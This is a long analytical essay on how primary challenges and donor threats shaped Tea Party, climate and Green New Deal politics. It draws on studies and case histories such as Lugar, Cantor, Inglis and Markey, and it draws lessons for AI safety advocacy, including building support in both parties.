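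The researchers called a county rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain on April 15, 2009, and 588 of the 2,758 counties they studied did. Rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008. Rain reduced the share of the population that protested by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average of 0.16 percent.

The differences between rainy and dry places were still there more than a year later. By 2010, dry counties had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organizers for their size. They also had far larger rallies on the next tax day. In a survey just before the 2010 election, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, when the average was 12 percent. Republican candidates for the House got more votes in dry counties, by 1.04 percent of the population. Dividing that gain by the loss of protesters gives the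 number of Republican votes that went with each extra protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The published estimate is 12.6 additional votes per protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. A protester has only one vote, so most of the gain must have come from people the protesters later persuaded or brought to the polls. The calculation is valid only if rain affected votes solely by reducing attendance. Rain may also have made the rallies duller or kept reporters away, and newspapers in rainy areas did run about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week. In that case, the estimate per protester is too high, but the estimate for the whole event is not.

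Madestam and colleagues measured the effect on legislators using the American Conservative Union's ratings, which score members from 0 to 100 on votes the Union selects. In 2010, House members from dry districts scored 3.2 to 4.3 points higher than similar members from rainy ones. That year's rating covered 24 votes, worth about 4.2 points each, so the difference is roughly one vote in 24. Fowler and Fu found a shift of about one vote in 430 after primary day, but they counted every kind of House vote, while the Union picks votes that divide conservatives from liberals.

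The researchers checked this result by repeating the calculation with rainfall from hundreds of other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected the Tea Party. About 9 percent of those days produced an apparent effect on the 2010 ratings at least as large as the original estimate, in either direction. Only 1 percent matched the result for attendance, so the result for legislators is less secure.

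Members may have moved for reasons other than primaries. The sample included Democrats, who had more to fear from the general election, and dry weather on the day of the rallies made Democratic incumbents about nine percentage points more likely to retire. But members seem to have reacted to the groups that grew out of the rallies, rather than simply treating the crowds as a poll. Rain doesn't reflect what voters think, so a mistaken impression from one day's crowd should have faded as members learned more. Instead, the estimated effect was larger in 2010 than in 2009.

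### Activists, opinion and endorsements

In 2012 an adviser to Mitt Romney, that year's Republican presidential candidate, told the conservative journalist Stephen Hayes that the Tea Party was a mood and not a movement. Hayes disagreed, as he recalls in *A New Era in Conservative Politics* (2016). *Tea Party Influence* (Bailey, Mummolo and Noel, 2012) measured both activism and public opinion. It measured activism by the number of people in each congressional district who had signed up with one of six national Tea Party organizations, and opinion by a survey that asked how people felt about the movement. It also recorded which candidates the national groups had endorsed and which House members had joined the Tea Party Caucus.

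Districts had an average of 402 registered Tea Party activists among roughly 700,000 residents. In 2010, the Republican share of the vote was about 2.9 points higher for every 360 additional activists in a district. Republicans had no such advantage in those districts in 2006 or 2008, before the movement existed. Public opinion of the Tea Party did not predict how well Republican candidates did once the researchers compared each district with its own past results.

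They then looked at four House votes in 2011 on which Republicans had split. For each, they estimated how much more likely a Republican was to take the Tea Party side in a district with many activists (about 580) than in one with few (about 220).

| Vote in 2011 | Many activists instead of few | Endorsement by FreedomWorks |
|---|---|---|
| Against a stopgap budget, March | 17 to 27 points likelier | No clear effect |
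| Against the debt-ceiling deal, August | 12 to 16 points likelier | No clear effect |
| Against extending the Patriot Act | 10 to 11 points likelier | If anything, less likely |
| Against paying for a fighter-jet engine | 18 to 30 points likelier | Over 40 points likelier |

Favorable opinion of the Tea Party in a member's district made no reliable difference on any of the votes. FreedomWorks' endorsement clearly helped its cause only on the jet engine vote. The group had lobbied on that vote, writing to members that it was a "KEY VOTE" for its annual scorecard. It had also supported the Tea Party side on the budget votes, but Bailey and colleagues think that larger political concerns outweighed its influence on such closely watched votes.

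The effect of activism on members' overall voting scores also disappeared after controlling for how conservative those members had been before 2009. A movement can change a few votes it cares about while barely changing a member's overall record.

The table may understate the effect of opinion relative to that of activists. The survey averaged only 127 respondents per district and was not limited to Republican primary voters. Because districts with favorable opinion also tended to have more activists, the results may attribute some of the effect of primary voters' opinion to activists, who were measured better. Activists were also not distributed across districts by chance, as the rain was. Still, both studies suggest that local organizing matters, and a campaign on AI would need it as well as favorable polls.

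### Richard Lugar's seat

In 2012 FreedomWorks opposed Richard Lugar of Indiana and Orrin Hatch of Utah, who had both entered the Senate after the 1976 election. Hatch had voted more conservatively for several years and won his primary easily. Lugar hadn't changed his voting much. He had voted for the bank bailout, for Obama's two Supreme Court nominees and for a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Richard Mourdock, the state treasurer, beat him by about 20 points in the May primary with the help of local Tea Party groups and the Club for Growth.

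Besides his votes, Lugar had a residency problem. He hadn't owned a home in Indiana for decades, and a county election board had ruled that he couldn't vote from his old address. Members of Congress look for this sort of mistake when a colleague loses.

Mourdock told interviewers that bipartisanship should mean Democrats coming around to the Republican view. In an October debate he said that a pregnancy resulting from rape is something God intended. Joe Donnelly, a moderate Democrat, beat him by almost six points on the same day that Romney carried Indiana by ten. Almost any other Republican, including Lugar, would probably have won. The campaign against Lugar removed him, but his replacement was further from its views and held the seat for six years.

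### The price of an extreme nominee

Republicans had already lost winnable Senate races this way in 2010. In Delaware, Christine O'Donnell defeated Mike Castle, a former governor whom polls showed well ahead for November, in the primary and then lost the general election by more than 16 points. Tea Party favorites also lost in Nevada and Colorado. The party finished with 47 seats. Winning all three races would have given it 50, and the Democratic vice president would have broken ties. Burgess Everett, a reporter at Semafor, therefore exaggerated slightly when he wrote in 2026 that such primaries cost Republicans the Senate in 2010.

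These nominees were unusual in more ways than ideology, and people remember them because they lost. In 2015, the political scientist Andrew Hall published a more systematic test using House primaries from 1980 to 2010. He used donor records to estimate how extreme each candidate was, and selected contests between two candidates who were far apart. He then compared districts where the more extreme candidate barely won the primary with districts where that candidate barely lost. The outcome of such a close primary is almost a matter of luck, so the districts should otherwise be alike.

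Nominating the more extreme candidate lowered the party's general-election vote share by 8 to 12 points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 53 points. The party was still worse off eight years later because the other party's winner had gained the advantages of incumbency. In competitive districts, nominating an extreme Republican also led to representatives with more liberal voting records on average, since the winner was often a Democrat.

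Hall found almost no penalty in safe seats, where most voters support whomever their party nominates. In *Feeble Gatekeepers*, Albert and La Raja cite this as one reason for the movement's success. Insurgents could win safe seats, and even when they lost, they could get enough votes to scare other incumbents out of criticizing them.

Hall thought that any effect an extreme nominee had on later incumbents in the same seat must be small compared with the effect of losing the seat. His comparison doesn't cover incumbents in other districts, who may be more careful after seeing a colleague lose a primary. A group could therefore lose a seat and still gain votes from legislators elsewhere, although it would need several of those votes to make up for a loss like the one to Donnelly.

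More recent estimates of the penalty are smaller. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews two of them. Hall and two coauthors applied the close-primary method to state legislatures from 2000 to 2022 and found a loss of 2 to 5 points. A comparison not limited to close primaries showed that moderates' advantage in 2020 was about half as large as in 2000. Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Kistner studied House races and could not distinguish the penalty from zero from 2010 to 2016.

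However, Canes-Wrone and Kistner also found that incumbents continued to benefit from being moderate, probably because voters know more about them. A party that replaces a moderate incumbent in a primary therefore loses this benefit along with the other advantages of incumbency.

*The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, by Bonica, Rhee and Studen, reports an even smaller effect. It compares contests on the same ballot in the same precinct from 2016 to 2022, so the same people were voting in each. A typical difference in how extreme the candidates were changed the vote by only 0.6 points. But this method leaves out any effect on who turns up to vote. Hall and Thompson (2018), in *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?*, found that most of the penalty came from turnout, because extreme nominees lowered their own party's share of the people who voted. The 0.6-point estimate may therefore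 be right about persuasion but miss most of the penalty.

Analysts still disagree about how much moderation helps candidates. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) reports that its models of congressional races show a clear advantage for moderates. The newsletter Strength In Numbers argues that such estimates are too uncertain to guide a campaign. Even the low estimates of that advantage could decide a close race.

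All of these studies measure extremity on a left-right scale. A challenger who differed from the incumbent only on AI oversight would not be extreme in this sense and shouldn't incur the penalty. But since most challengers come from the party's flank, a group that supports whoever is available may end up backing a candidate who does.

### Eric Cantor and the immigration bill

In June 2013 the Senate voted 68 to 32 for a bill that combined more border enforcement with a path to citizenship for people in the country illegally. Marco Rubio of Florida, whom the Tea Party had helped elect in 2010, helped write the bill. House Republican leaders didn't bring it to a vote, although many people thought it would have passed with mostly Democratic support.

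Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, had done less for immigration reform than Rubio, but he had expressed support for legal status for people brought to the country as children. David Brat, an economics professor, ran against him in Virginia and accused him of favoring amnesty. Cantor spent about $5 million and Brat about $200,000, but Brat won by 11 points on June 10, 2014. National Tea Party groups spent almost nothing on the race. Local activists and talk-radio hosts such as Laura Ingraham helped Brat, who won with only about 36,000 votes.

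Cantor gave up his leadership post that summer and soon left Congress. Brat won by a wide margin in November, in what was then a safe Republican district, and lost the seat to a Democrat in 2018. By the end of June 2014, Speaker John Boehner had told Obama that the House wouldn't vote on immigration that year. Obama then tried to protect several million people from deportation by executive action, but the courts blocked the plan.

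Cantor's defeat probably turned a bill that was unlikely to pass into one that no Republican leader would take up. Many journalists credited Brat with killing the bill, but the evidence is mixed. Boehner had already said in February that the House was unlikely to act. In the weeks around the primary, thousands of children from Central America were arriving at the border, which made any bill harder to pass. On the day Cantor lost, Lindsey Graham, another author of the Senate bill, won his primary in South Carolina with 56 percent of the vote.

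The bill's opponents had an easy task because they only had to make the Speaker unwilling to hold a vote, without changing how any member would have voted. Studies of roll calls can't detect this kind of influence because the vote never takes place.

Other Republicans learned to fight back, and in 2014 Cornyn, Graham, McConnell and Thad Cochran of Mississippi all survived challengers from the right. Cochran trailed after the first round but won the runoff by about two points, partly by appealing to Black voters who usually supported Democrats. Mississippi allowed them to vote in either party's primary. Only two Republican senators lost primaries in the 15 years before the spring of 2026, which Everett attributes to the party's quiet work to protect incumbents.

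### The shutdown and the health law

Republicans won the House in 2010 on a promise to repeal the health law, and they voted to repeal or change it dozens of times over the next four years. The bills failed because Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. Congress had to pass a spending bill by October 1, 2013. That summer, Mike Lee and Ted Cruz, a Texas senator who had won his own primary with Tea Party support, proposed that Republicans get around the Democrats by refusing any spending bill that paid for the health law. FreedomWorks, the Club for Growth and Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of a conservative think tank, supported the idea and pressed Republicans who doubted it.

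Much of the law's money didn't depend on the annual spending bills, so the new insurance marketplaces opened on October 1, the day the government shut down. Republicans then reduced their demand from defunding the law to delaying the law, and then to smaller changes. One of them, Marlin Stutzman of Indiana, said his side had to get something out of the fight but added, "I don't know what that even is." After 16 days Congress reopened the government with the votes of all the Democrats and a minority of House Republicans. The only concession on the health law was a stricter check on the incomes of people who claimed its subsidies.

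Boehner later called the shutdown a "predictable disaster" and said he had gone along because his members wanted the fight. Skocpol and Tervo write in *Democracy* that the movement generally pushed Republican officials to refuse the ordinary bargaining of government. In a Gallup poll that October, 28 percent of Americans had a favorable view of the Republican Party, the lowest figure for either party since Gallup began asking in 1992. The damage didn't last, and Republicans gained nine Senate seats a year later.

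In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress but still couldn't repeal the Affordable Care Act. House leaders withdrew their first bill because members on the right thought it kept too much of the law, while moderates thought it would take insurance from too many people. Activists had demanded repeal for seven years without agreeing on what should follow, or on whether government should help people buy insurance. Many of their supporters depended on public programs.

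A narrower bill failed in the Senate by 49 to 51. Donnelly, who held Lugar's old seat, voted against it. If a Republican had held the seat and voted yes, the vote would have been tied at 50, and the vice president could have passed the bill and sent it back to the House. Murkowski, whom the Tea Party had tried to remove in 2010, was one of three Republicans who voted no. She had already won once without the party's nomination and had less reason than most to fear its primary voters.

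### What the movement got

The Tea Party's clearest gains were inside the Republican Party. Its activists took over many local and state party organizations, as Albert and La Raja describe, and the political scientist Rachel Blum said in the Niskanen Center's *How the Tea Party Paved the Way for Donald Trump* (2018) that they worked as a party within the party. In government, the movement was much better at blocking policies than enacting them. It helped block immigration reform and, after 2010, climate legislation. The Supreme Court let states refuse the health law's Medicaid expansion in 2012, and more than 20 states were still refusing at the end of 2014. One chamber or one governor could stop a bill, and activists didn't have to agree on an alternative.

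Federal spending was the main exception. In the summer of 2011, House Republicans refused to raise the legal limit on government debt without large spending cuts. The standoff ended with a deal to reduce spending by more than $2.1 trillion over ten years. Spending on the programs that Congress funds each year fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to about $1.18 trillion in 2014, partly because the Iraq War ended.

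The same tactic worked in 2011 and failed in 2013, probably because Republicans wanted spending cuts the first time and wanted to defund the Affordable Care Act the second. Obama could agree to smaller cuts than they asked for, but he was never going to give up his best-known law. After 2011 he had also resolved not to bargain over the debt limit again.

Many of the movement's allies in the House didn't see the 2011 deal as a victory. Sixty-six Republicans voted against it, and they came disproportionately from districts with the most Tea Party activists. The deal passed because 95 Democrats supported it. Congress later loosened the spending limits in 2013, 2015 and 2018, each time with dozens of Republican votes.

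## Climate policy: primary pressure in both parties

Climate change resembles AI safety more closely than immigration or federal spending does. Scientists warned about it long before most people noticed any effects, the proposed laws were technical and burdened rich industries, and few voters ranked it first. Republican activists used primary threats to stop climate laws, and a decade later Democratic activists used them to demand one.

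### Republicans who supported climate laws

Most of the early proposals were for cap-and-trade or a carbon tax. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions of a pollutant, and companies buy and sell permits to emit it. Under a carbon tax, companies pay a set price for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed a law creating a cap-and-trade program for the pollutants that cause acid rain in 1990. John McCain, the party's presidential nominee in 2008, had sponsored a similar program for greenhouse gases.

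Republican support for climate bills was once common, then nearly vanished. The 1988 figures come from *Dark Money*, a chapter in a 2020 report by Senate Democrats.

| Year | Measure | Republican support |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Senate energy bill with a carbon dioxide target | 5 of 18 cosponsors |
| 1988 | House bill on global warming | 14 of 39 cosponsors |
| 2009 | House vote for cap-and-trade | 8 of 219 yes votes |
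| 2010 | Senate versions of cap-and-trade | None |
| 2018 | House resolution against a carbon tax | 97 percent of Republicans voted for it |

As late as 2007, both of Alaska's Republican senators, Ted Stevens and Lisa Murkowski, cosponsored a cap-and-trade bill. After 2010, Republicans in Congress worked little with Democrats on climate until 2018, when Carlos Curbelo, whose Florida district regularly flooded, proposed a carbon tax of $24 a ton. WRI's *After Nearly a Decade, A Step Toward Bipartisan Engagement in Congress* welcomed his bill. Curbelo lost his seat that November to a Democrat, not to a primary challenger.

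### Bob Inglis and the climate pledge

Bob Inglis represented a safe Republican district around Greenville and Spartanburg, South Carolina. In 2009 he introduced a carbon tax that would have returned the money through lower payroll taxes. He voted against the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill. In June 2010 he came second in a five-way primary, and two weeks later Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, beat him in the runoff by 71 to 29 percent.

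Inglis blamed several of his positions but thought climate had hurt him most. He called it his "most enduring heresy," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate*. He had also opposed President George W. Bush's troop surge in Iraq, voted for the 2008 bank bailout, and told voters to turn off the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*, he also blamed his refusal to go along with conspiracy theories about Obama.

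Many conservatives cared more about the bailout. The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, ‘Bailout Bob’ Inglis* celebrated his defeat for that reason and noted that Gresham Barrett, another South Carolina congressman who had voted for the bailout, lost the nomination for governor the same night by 65 to 35 percent. Jeff Flake of Arizona, by contrast, had voted against the bailout, and he easily won a Republican Senate primary in 2012 despite having cosponsored Inglis's carbon tax.

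Of the eight House Republicans who voted for cap-and-trade in 2009, only Mike Castle of Delaware lost a primary in 2010, and that was for an open Senate seat. So Republicans could survive a vote for climate legislation, at least in the kinds of districts those eight represented. Inglis's defeat still became the standard warning to other Republicans, who had no way to tell how much of it was due to climate.

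Some conservative groups wanted them to draw that conclusion. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that the oil and chemical billionaires Charles and David Koch funded, had launched its "No Climate Tax" pledge in 2008. Signers promised to oppose any climate legislation that included "a net increase in government revenue." Inglis's bill arguably included no such increase, since its payroll tax cut would have used up the money, but this made no apparent difference to his opponents.

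The Anchorage Daily News' *How the GOP came to view climate change as fake science* (2017) reported that 165 members of Congress and candidates had signed the pledge against climate action by Election Day 2010, including 83 of the 92 incoming first-time members. Facing South's *NC lawmakers embrace Koch-backed pledge against climate action* (2013) reported that the signers included 25 senators and 144 House members by mid-2013.

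Many signers would have opposed climate bills anyway, so these numbers don't measure how many minds the pledge changed. A candidate who had not yet taken a position lost nothing by signing. But the pledge made it harder to compromise later, because a signer would have to break a written promise that a challenger could quote in an advertisement.

Tim Phillips, the group's president, openly said that its spending was meant to frighten other Republicans. After 2010, he said, green energy disappeared from Republican advertisements partly because of polling and partly because of "the visceral example of what happened to their colleagues." The group also warned Republicans that supporting a carbon tax would put them at "a severe disadvantage in the Republican nomination process," a warning later quoted by the Democratic senators Whitehouse, Reid and colleagues. These accounts may overstate Phillips's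 influence, since he had reason to exaggerate it and the senators had reason to believe him.

Richard Lugar, who lost in 2012 for several reasons, said some opponents had used his climate views against him and that other Republicans were "very sensitive to that possibility." Fred Upton of Michigan had called climate change a serious problem, but in 2010 he deleted references to it from his website to help his bid to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He won the chairmanship. Party colleagues choose committee chairs, so Upton had to worry about other Republicans in Congress as well as those in his district.

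### Skocpol's account of the cap-and-trade defeat

In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a cap-and-trade bill written mainly by the Democrats Henry Waxman of California and Ed Markey of Massachusetts. The Senate's Democratic leaders gave up on a companion bill in July 2010 because no version had close to 60 votes.

Environmental leaders mostly blamed the climate bill's failure on the recession or on President Obama for not pushing harder. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, finds both explanations inadequate because Congress passed the health law during the same recession, and Obama had listed both health reform and climate legislation as priorities in his first budget message. She compares how supporters of the two bills organized.

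The cap-and-trade bill grew out of the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large companies and environmental organizations. The alliance negotiated a detailed plan and expected a few Republican senators, above all McCain, to complete a bipartisan deal. When Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress at public meetings in the summer of 2009, the bill's supporters had almost nobody to send. Supporters of the health law were also slow to respond, but eventually did so through a national coalition of unions, nurses and consumer groups.

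Skocpol argues that the Republicans the alliance was counting on were no longer available. With enough leverage within one party, opponents could get its senators to block the bill without persuading most Americans. She calls the Tea Party the "enforcer" of a refusal to compromise that Republican leaders might not have been able to maintain alone. McCain faced a primary challenge in 2010 from J. D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host, and wanted nothing to do with the bill.

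That challenge can't be the whole explanation for McCain. In Skocpol's figures, his environmental voting scores had already fallen below those of Republican leaders in 2007, when he was competing for the presidential nomination. He may well have been responding to Republican primary voters both times, but the Tea Party didn't exist in 2007.

Another problem with her comparison is that Democrats passed the health law without Republican votes, but their senators from coal and oil states were unlikely to support limits on carbon. Better organizing might not have changed that. Because Democrats were divided, the climate bill could not pass without some moderate Republicans, which is also why threats against a few of them were so effective. When she published the report, critics accused her of blaming environmentalists for the defeat, and she replied in Grist that she had named Republican extremism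 as the main problem. She advised environmentalists to build organizations across the country because bargaining in Washington would not be enough.

### The Green New Deal

Democratic activists began using primary threats over climate after Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez defeated Joe Crowley in a New York primary in June 2018. She won by about 57 to 43 percent, with fewer than 17,000 votes. Justice Democrats, a group formed to challenge Democratic incumbents from the left, had recruited her. She campaigned mainly on health care, housing, immigration and Crowley's corporate donors. Her platform included a Green New Deal, but it probably won her few votes.

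The Sunrise Movement, an organization of young climate activists founded in 2017, connected primary pressure to climate policy. A week after the November 2018 election, its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, to demand a special committee to write a Green New Deal. Ocasio-Cortez joined them. Some former Sunrise organizers now work on AI.

Supporters of a Green New Deal stated the primary threat openly. In January 2019, Common Dreams (2019) publicized polling that it said showed House Democrats could lose primaries if they didn't support one. *Memo*, by McElwee and NoiseCat for the progressive polling group Data for Progress, reported that 46 percent of likely Democratic primary voters would disapprove if their representative opposed a Green New Deal, while 26 percent would approve. Expressing disapproval in a poll is a much smaller step than voting for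 an unknown challenger, and most of these voters would have had other reasons to like their incumbent.

But signing the Green New Deal resolution required little of legislators. More than 40 House Democrats backed it before its release, according to Fortune (2019), while several advocacy groups made their endorsements conditional on the final wording. About 100 House Democrats eventually cosponsored it, and every major Democratic presidential candidate supported it. Pelosi was skeptical, telling Politico, "The green dream or whatever they call it, nobody knows what it is."

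Ocasio-Cortez and Markey introduced the nonbinding resolution in February 2019. It proposed a ten-year national effort to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, upgrade every building in the country and provide millions of well-paid jobs. In March, Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, forced a vote to embarrass Democrats. Forty-three senators voted "present," including Markey and the other sponsors, and four others joined the Republicans in voting no, so the result was 0 to 57. The sponsors called the vote a stunt, but voting "present" also let Democrats avoid choosing between the activists and more cautious voters.

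Cosponsoring the Green New Deal resolution gave incumbents little protection from primary challengers who had other complaints against them. Eliot Engel of New York and Lacy Clay of Missouri both cosponsored it, but in 2020 they lost primaries to Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, whom Justice Democrats supported. The challengers' complaints included the incumbents' age, their time in office and, in Engel's case, his foreign policy. Bowman and Bush lost their own primaries in 2024 despite support from Sunrise.

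Markey's own primary in September 2020 was a better example of how climate activists could help a legislator. He was 74, had been in Congress since 1976, and was running against Joe Kennedy III, a younger congressman from a famous political family. Early polls had Kennedy well ahead. Both men supported the Green New Deal and hardly disagreed on climate, but Markey had led on the issue. Sunrise members volunteered for him, Ocasio-Cortez endorsed him, and he won by about 55 to 45 percent. Other Democrats could see that taking up an activist group's cause early might bring help in a primary, an incentive that punishment alone doesn't provide.

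### What became law

Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 without any Republican votes. It provided roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly through tax credits. Sponsors of the Green New Deal counted it as a victory for their movement, though it differed a good deal from what they had asked for. Republicans repealed much of it in 2025.

| Green New Deal resolution, 2019 | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | After the 2025 law |
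|---|---|---|
| All electricity from clean sources | Tax credits for clean power, with no requirement to build it | Early end to wind and solar credits; nuclear, geothermal and hydrogen credits kept |
| Upgrades to all existing buildings | Tax credits and rebates for home improvements | Home tax credits ended in December 2025 |
| Zero-emission transport and high-speed rail | Credits of up to $7,500 for electric cars | Car credits ended in September 2025 |
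| A guaranteed job | Larger credits for builders that pay prevailing wages | Wage rule still applies to the remaining credits |

Activists' clearest influence came through the presidential primary. After Joe Biden defeated Bernie Sanders, whom Sunrise had endorsed, Biden needed Sanders's voters in November and so had reason to bargain with them. The two camps set up a joint climate task force, and Sanders appointed Sunrise's executive director, Varshini Prakash, to it. Biden's proposed climate spending rose from $1.7 trillion over ten years to $2 trillion over four.

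In the Senate, the law depended on Joe Manchin of West Virginia, because Democrats had no votes to spare. Manchin had already blocked a program to pay utilities for switching to clean power and penalize those that didn't. A primary challenge posed little threat to him. In 2018 he beat Paula Jean Swearengin, a challenger backed by Justice Democrats, by 70 to 30 percent. Any Democrat to his left would almost certainly have lost the seat in the general election.

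Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader who reached the final deal with Manchin, was easier to threaten. Journalists had speculated for two years that Ocasio-Cortez would run against him in 2022, which may have encouraged him to keep climate on the agenda. But he won renomination unopposed in June and announced the deal in late July, so he no longer faced a primary when he made the concessions that got it passed.

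By 2025, opponents of the act were calling its tax credits part of the Green New Deal. The American Energy Alliance and 31 other groups asked Congress to repeal "green new deal subsidies," and Americans for Prosperity attacked the "Green New Scam." The law passed on a party-line vote and would have had opponents anyway, but the resolution had given them a label that was already unpopular with Republican voters.

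E&E News' *Where are the climate Republicans?* recounts that 21 House Republicans had signed letters urging leniency for the energy credits. In May the House still passed a bill that ended the wind and solar credits quickly, by 215 to 214. One more Republican voting no would have defeated it. The bill also contained Trump's tax cuts, so members could not easily defend the credits without opposing the president's main legislation. The Senate softened the cuts to the credits before the bill became law in July.

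Congress is no closer to passing a carbon price, the policy Inglis lost his seat supporting. C2ES's *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* (2026) counted eight proposals and found that none had clear momentum.

### Did primaries make climate a party issue?

The split began too early for the primaries of 2010 to have caused it. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on the votes it selects. Skocpol calculated the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican:

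| Year | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 |
| 1980 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 29 |
| 2000 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 |

The gap grew by 44.5 points after 1990, and 34.5 of those points came before 2000. Boatright found that challenges from the right to Republican House incumbents were rare through 2008. The scores are an imperfect measure because the League began including more climate votes in the 1990s, which may have divided the parties more than older questions about clean water. Still, the change is too large and too early to attribute to the Tea Party or the pledge.

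Party sorting is one alternative explanation. Republicans replaced conservative Southern Democrats over these decades, and the parties came to represent different kinds of places. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, found that energy and mining workers made up a slightly larger share of Democratic members' constituents than of Republicans' in 1971–1972. By 2015–2016, their share was three times as large among Republicans' constituents as among Democrats'. To test whether this explained the voting gap, he looked at states with one senator from each party. Those senators represent the same people, yet their votes differed about as much as the parties' votes did in the whole Senate, so geography can't explain most of the split. Pressure from primaries or donors could still contribute, because a state's two senators face different primary voters and raise money from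 different people.

*Dark Money* blames fossil fuel donors for the collapse of bipartisan work on climate, which it says came after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed unlimited independent spending in January 2010. But only eight House Republicans had voted for cap-and-trade seven months earlier, so the decision can explain at most the end of the collapse. An older campaign against environmentalism fits the timing better. Skocpol describes a study of 141 books skeptical of environmentalism published between 1972 and 2005, which found that 130 had links to conservative think tanks. The number of these books rose quickly in the 1990s, as Republican votes were changing. She cautions that the books don't prove what caused the change, but they are a sign of a broader campaign. The effects of donors and primaries are also hard to separate, because a donor's most effective threat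 may be to fund a primary challenger.

Voters seem to have followed politicians on climate more than they led them. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined polls into a quarterly index of public concern about climate, starting in 2002. Concern fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills, and rose when Democrats spoke about the threat. Political scientists call such signals from politicians elite cues. Severe weather made no significant difference to concern.

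The Green New Deal went through the same process in a few months. In December 2018, 57 percent of conservative Republicans supported it after reading a description that didn't mention its advocates' party, according to MPR News' *Survey* (2018). By April 2019, after Ocasio-Cortez had become its public face and Fox News had covered it heavily, only about a third of them did. In May, the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members under Mike Johnson, said that much of the plan had "no connection at all to climate change." This was easy to argue because the resolution also included promises on jobs, housing and health care.

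Primary pressure probably came late in this sequence and made the split harder to reverse. By 2010, Republican politicians and broadcasters had already taught many of the party's voters to distrust climate laws, so a challenger could use the issue against an incumbent. The anti-carbon-tax resolution had 155 cosponsors in 2013 and 48 in 2018, according to republicEn, the group Inglis founded to promote conservative climate policy. Nearly all Republican members still voted for it in 2018.

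### Lessons for AI safety

*Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, from the AI research group AI Impacts, argues that the partisan split was avoidable and made laws harder to pass. Its most important recommendation is to form alliances in both parties. Environmentalists worked closely with Al Gore as he rose from the House to the vice presidency. The paper says they should have cultivated rising Republicans at the same time, and shouldn't have given up once the issue started to look partisan. In 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate skepticism.

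The post also advises against pushing badly designed bills that are likely to lose, such as the 1993 energy tax, which had exemptions for favored industries. It warns against taking positions on unrelated issues to please allies, since fewer people agree with a group on both the environment and abortion than on the environment alone. It recommends working locally, where party lines are weaker. It acknowledges that this is one case and that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more of the blame.

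A primary campaign can easily violate this advice. Challengers from a party's flank also run on the rest of that flank's program, as Ocasio-Cortez did. If most of AI safety groups' challengers were progressives, Republicans would have reason to treat AI oversight as a progressive cause, even if their own voters currently favor oversight.

Support in both parties isn't enough. Cap-and-trade had Republican supporters, including McCain, Lugar and Castle, but lost them when supporting it became dangerous in Republican primaries. Opponents of AI oversight could put its Republican supporters in the same danger, at far lower cost than persuading the public. A group that persuades a Republican to sponsor an AI bill would need money and volunteers ready for that member's next primary, as Sunrise had for Markey.

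## Threats from donors and from a president

Sunrise needed volunteers to help Markey, and the Tea Party had the most influence where many activists lived. Rich donors can threaten a legislator without volunteers, and a president can do it with a social media post. Anyone who uses primaries to move legislators on AI will have to compete with both.

### How AIPAC and Fairshake work

Most interest groups donate so that whoever wins will take their calls. They give to incumbents who are sure to win and, in close races, often to both candidates. In 2025, the blog Astral Codex Ten described how two groups had departed from this practice. Its author supports AI safety laws and was asking readers to fund candidates who do too.

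The older of the two is AIPAC, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, which lobbies for US support of Israel. Its super PAC, the United Democracy Project, spends millions of dollars against a few candidates. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.) AIPAC's supporters also give directly to candidates, who prefer this money because they control how it is spent. The law caps direct gifts at about $7,000 per donor, so matching one maximum gift takes 280 people giving $25 each. AIPAC has many committed supporters who can afford the maximum, and a lone billionaire can't match their combined direct gifts because the cap applies to billionaires too.

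Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry funds, took up the same approach for the 2024 election and raised $260 million, compared with AIPAC's $87 million. Most of Fairshake's money came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the companies Coinbase and Ripple. It has a Democratic arm, Protect Progress, and a Republican arm, Defend American Jobs.

The crypto industry's campaign advertisements usually don't mention crypto, since hardly any voters care about it. They attack whatever voters dislike most about the target. A group can therefore defeat a legislator over an issue that, like AI, changes few votes by itself. Other members of Congress follow politics for a living, so they will know why the group spent the money.

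### Jamaal Bowman and Katie Porter

Bowman, a New York Democrat, was one of the sharpest critics of Israel in the House. In 2024 the United Democracy Project spent about $14.5 million on his primary. Much of its advertising portrayed him as disloyal to President Biden, citing his votes against the infrastructure law and the 2023 deal to raise the debt limit. Fairshake spent about $2 million more. Bowman lost to George Latimer, the Westchester County executive, by about 17 points.

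Bowman had other problems. In 2023 the House censured him for setting off a fire alarm in a House office building when there was no fire. Redistricting had removed some of his Bronx supporters from the district. Latimer was already well known in most of the district, and a poll for a pro-Israel group showed him ahead before the United Democracy Project began advertising. Many voters there also cared about Israel, regardless of what the advertisements were about. The money probably did more to widen Latimer's margin than to decide the race.

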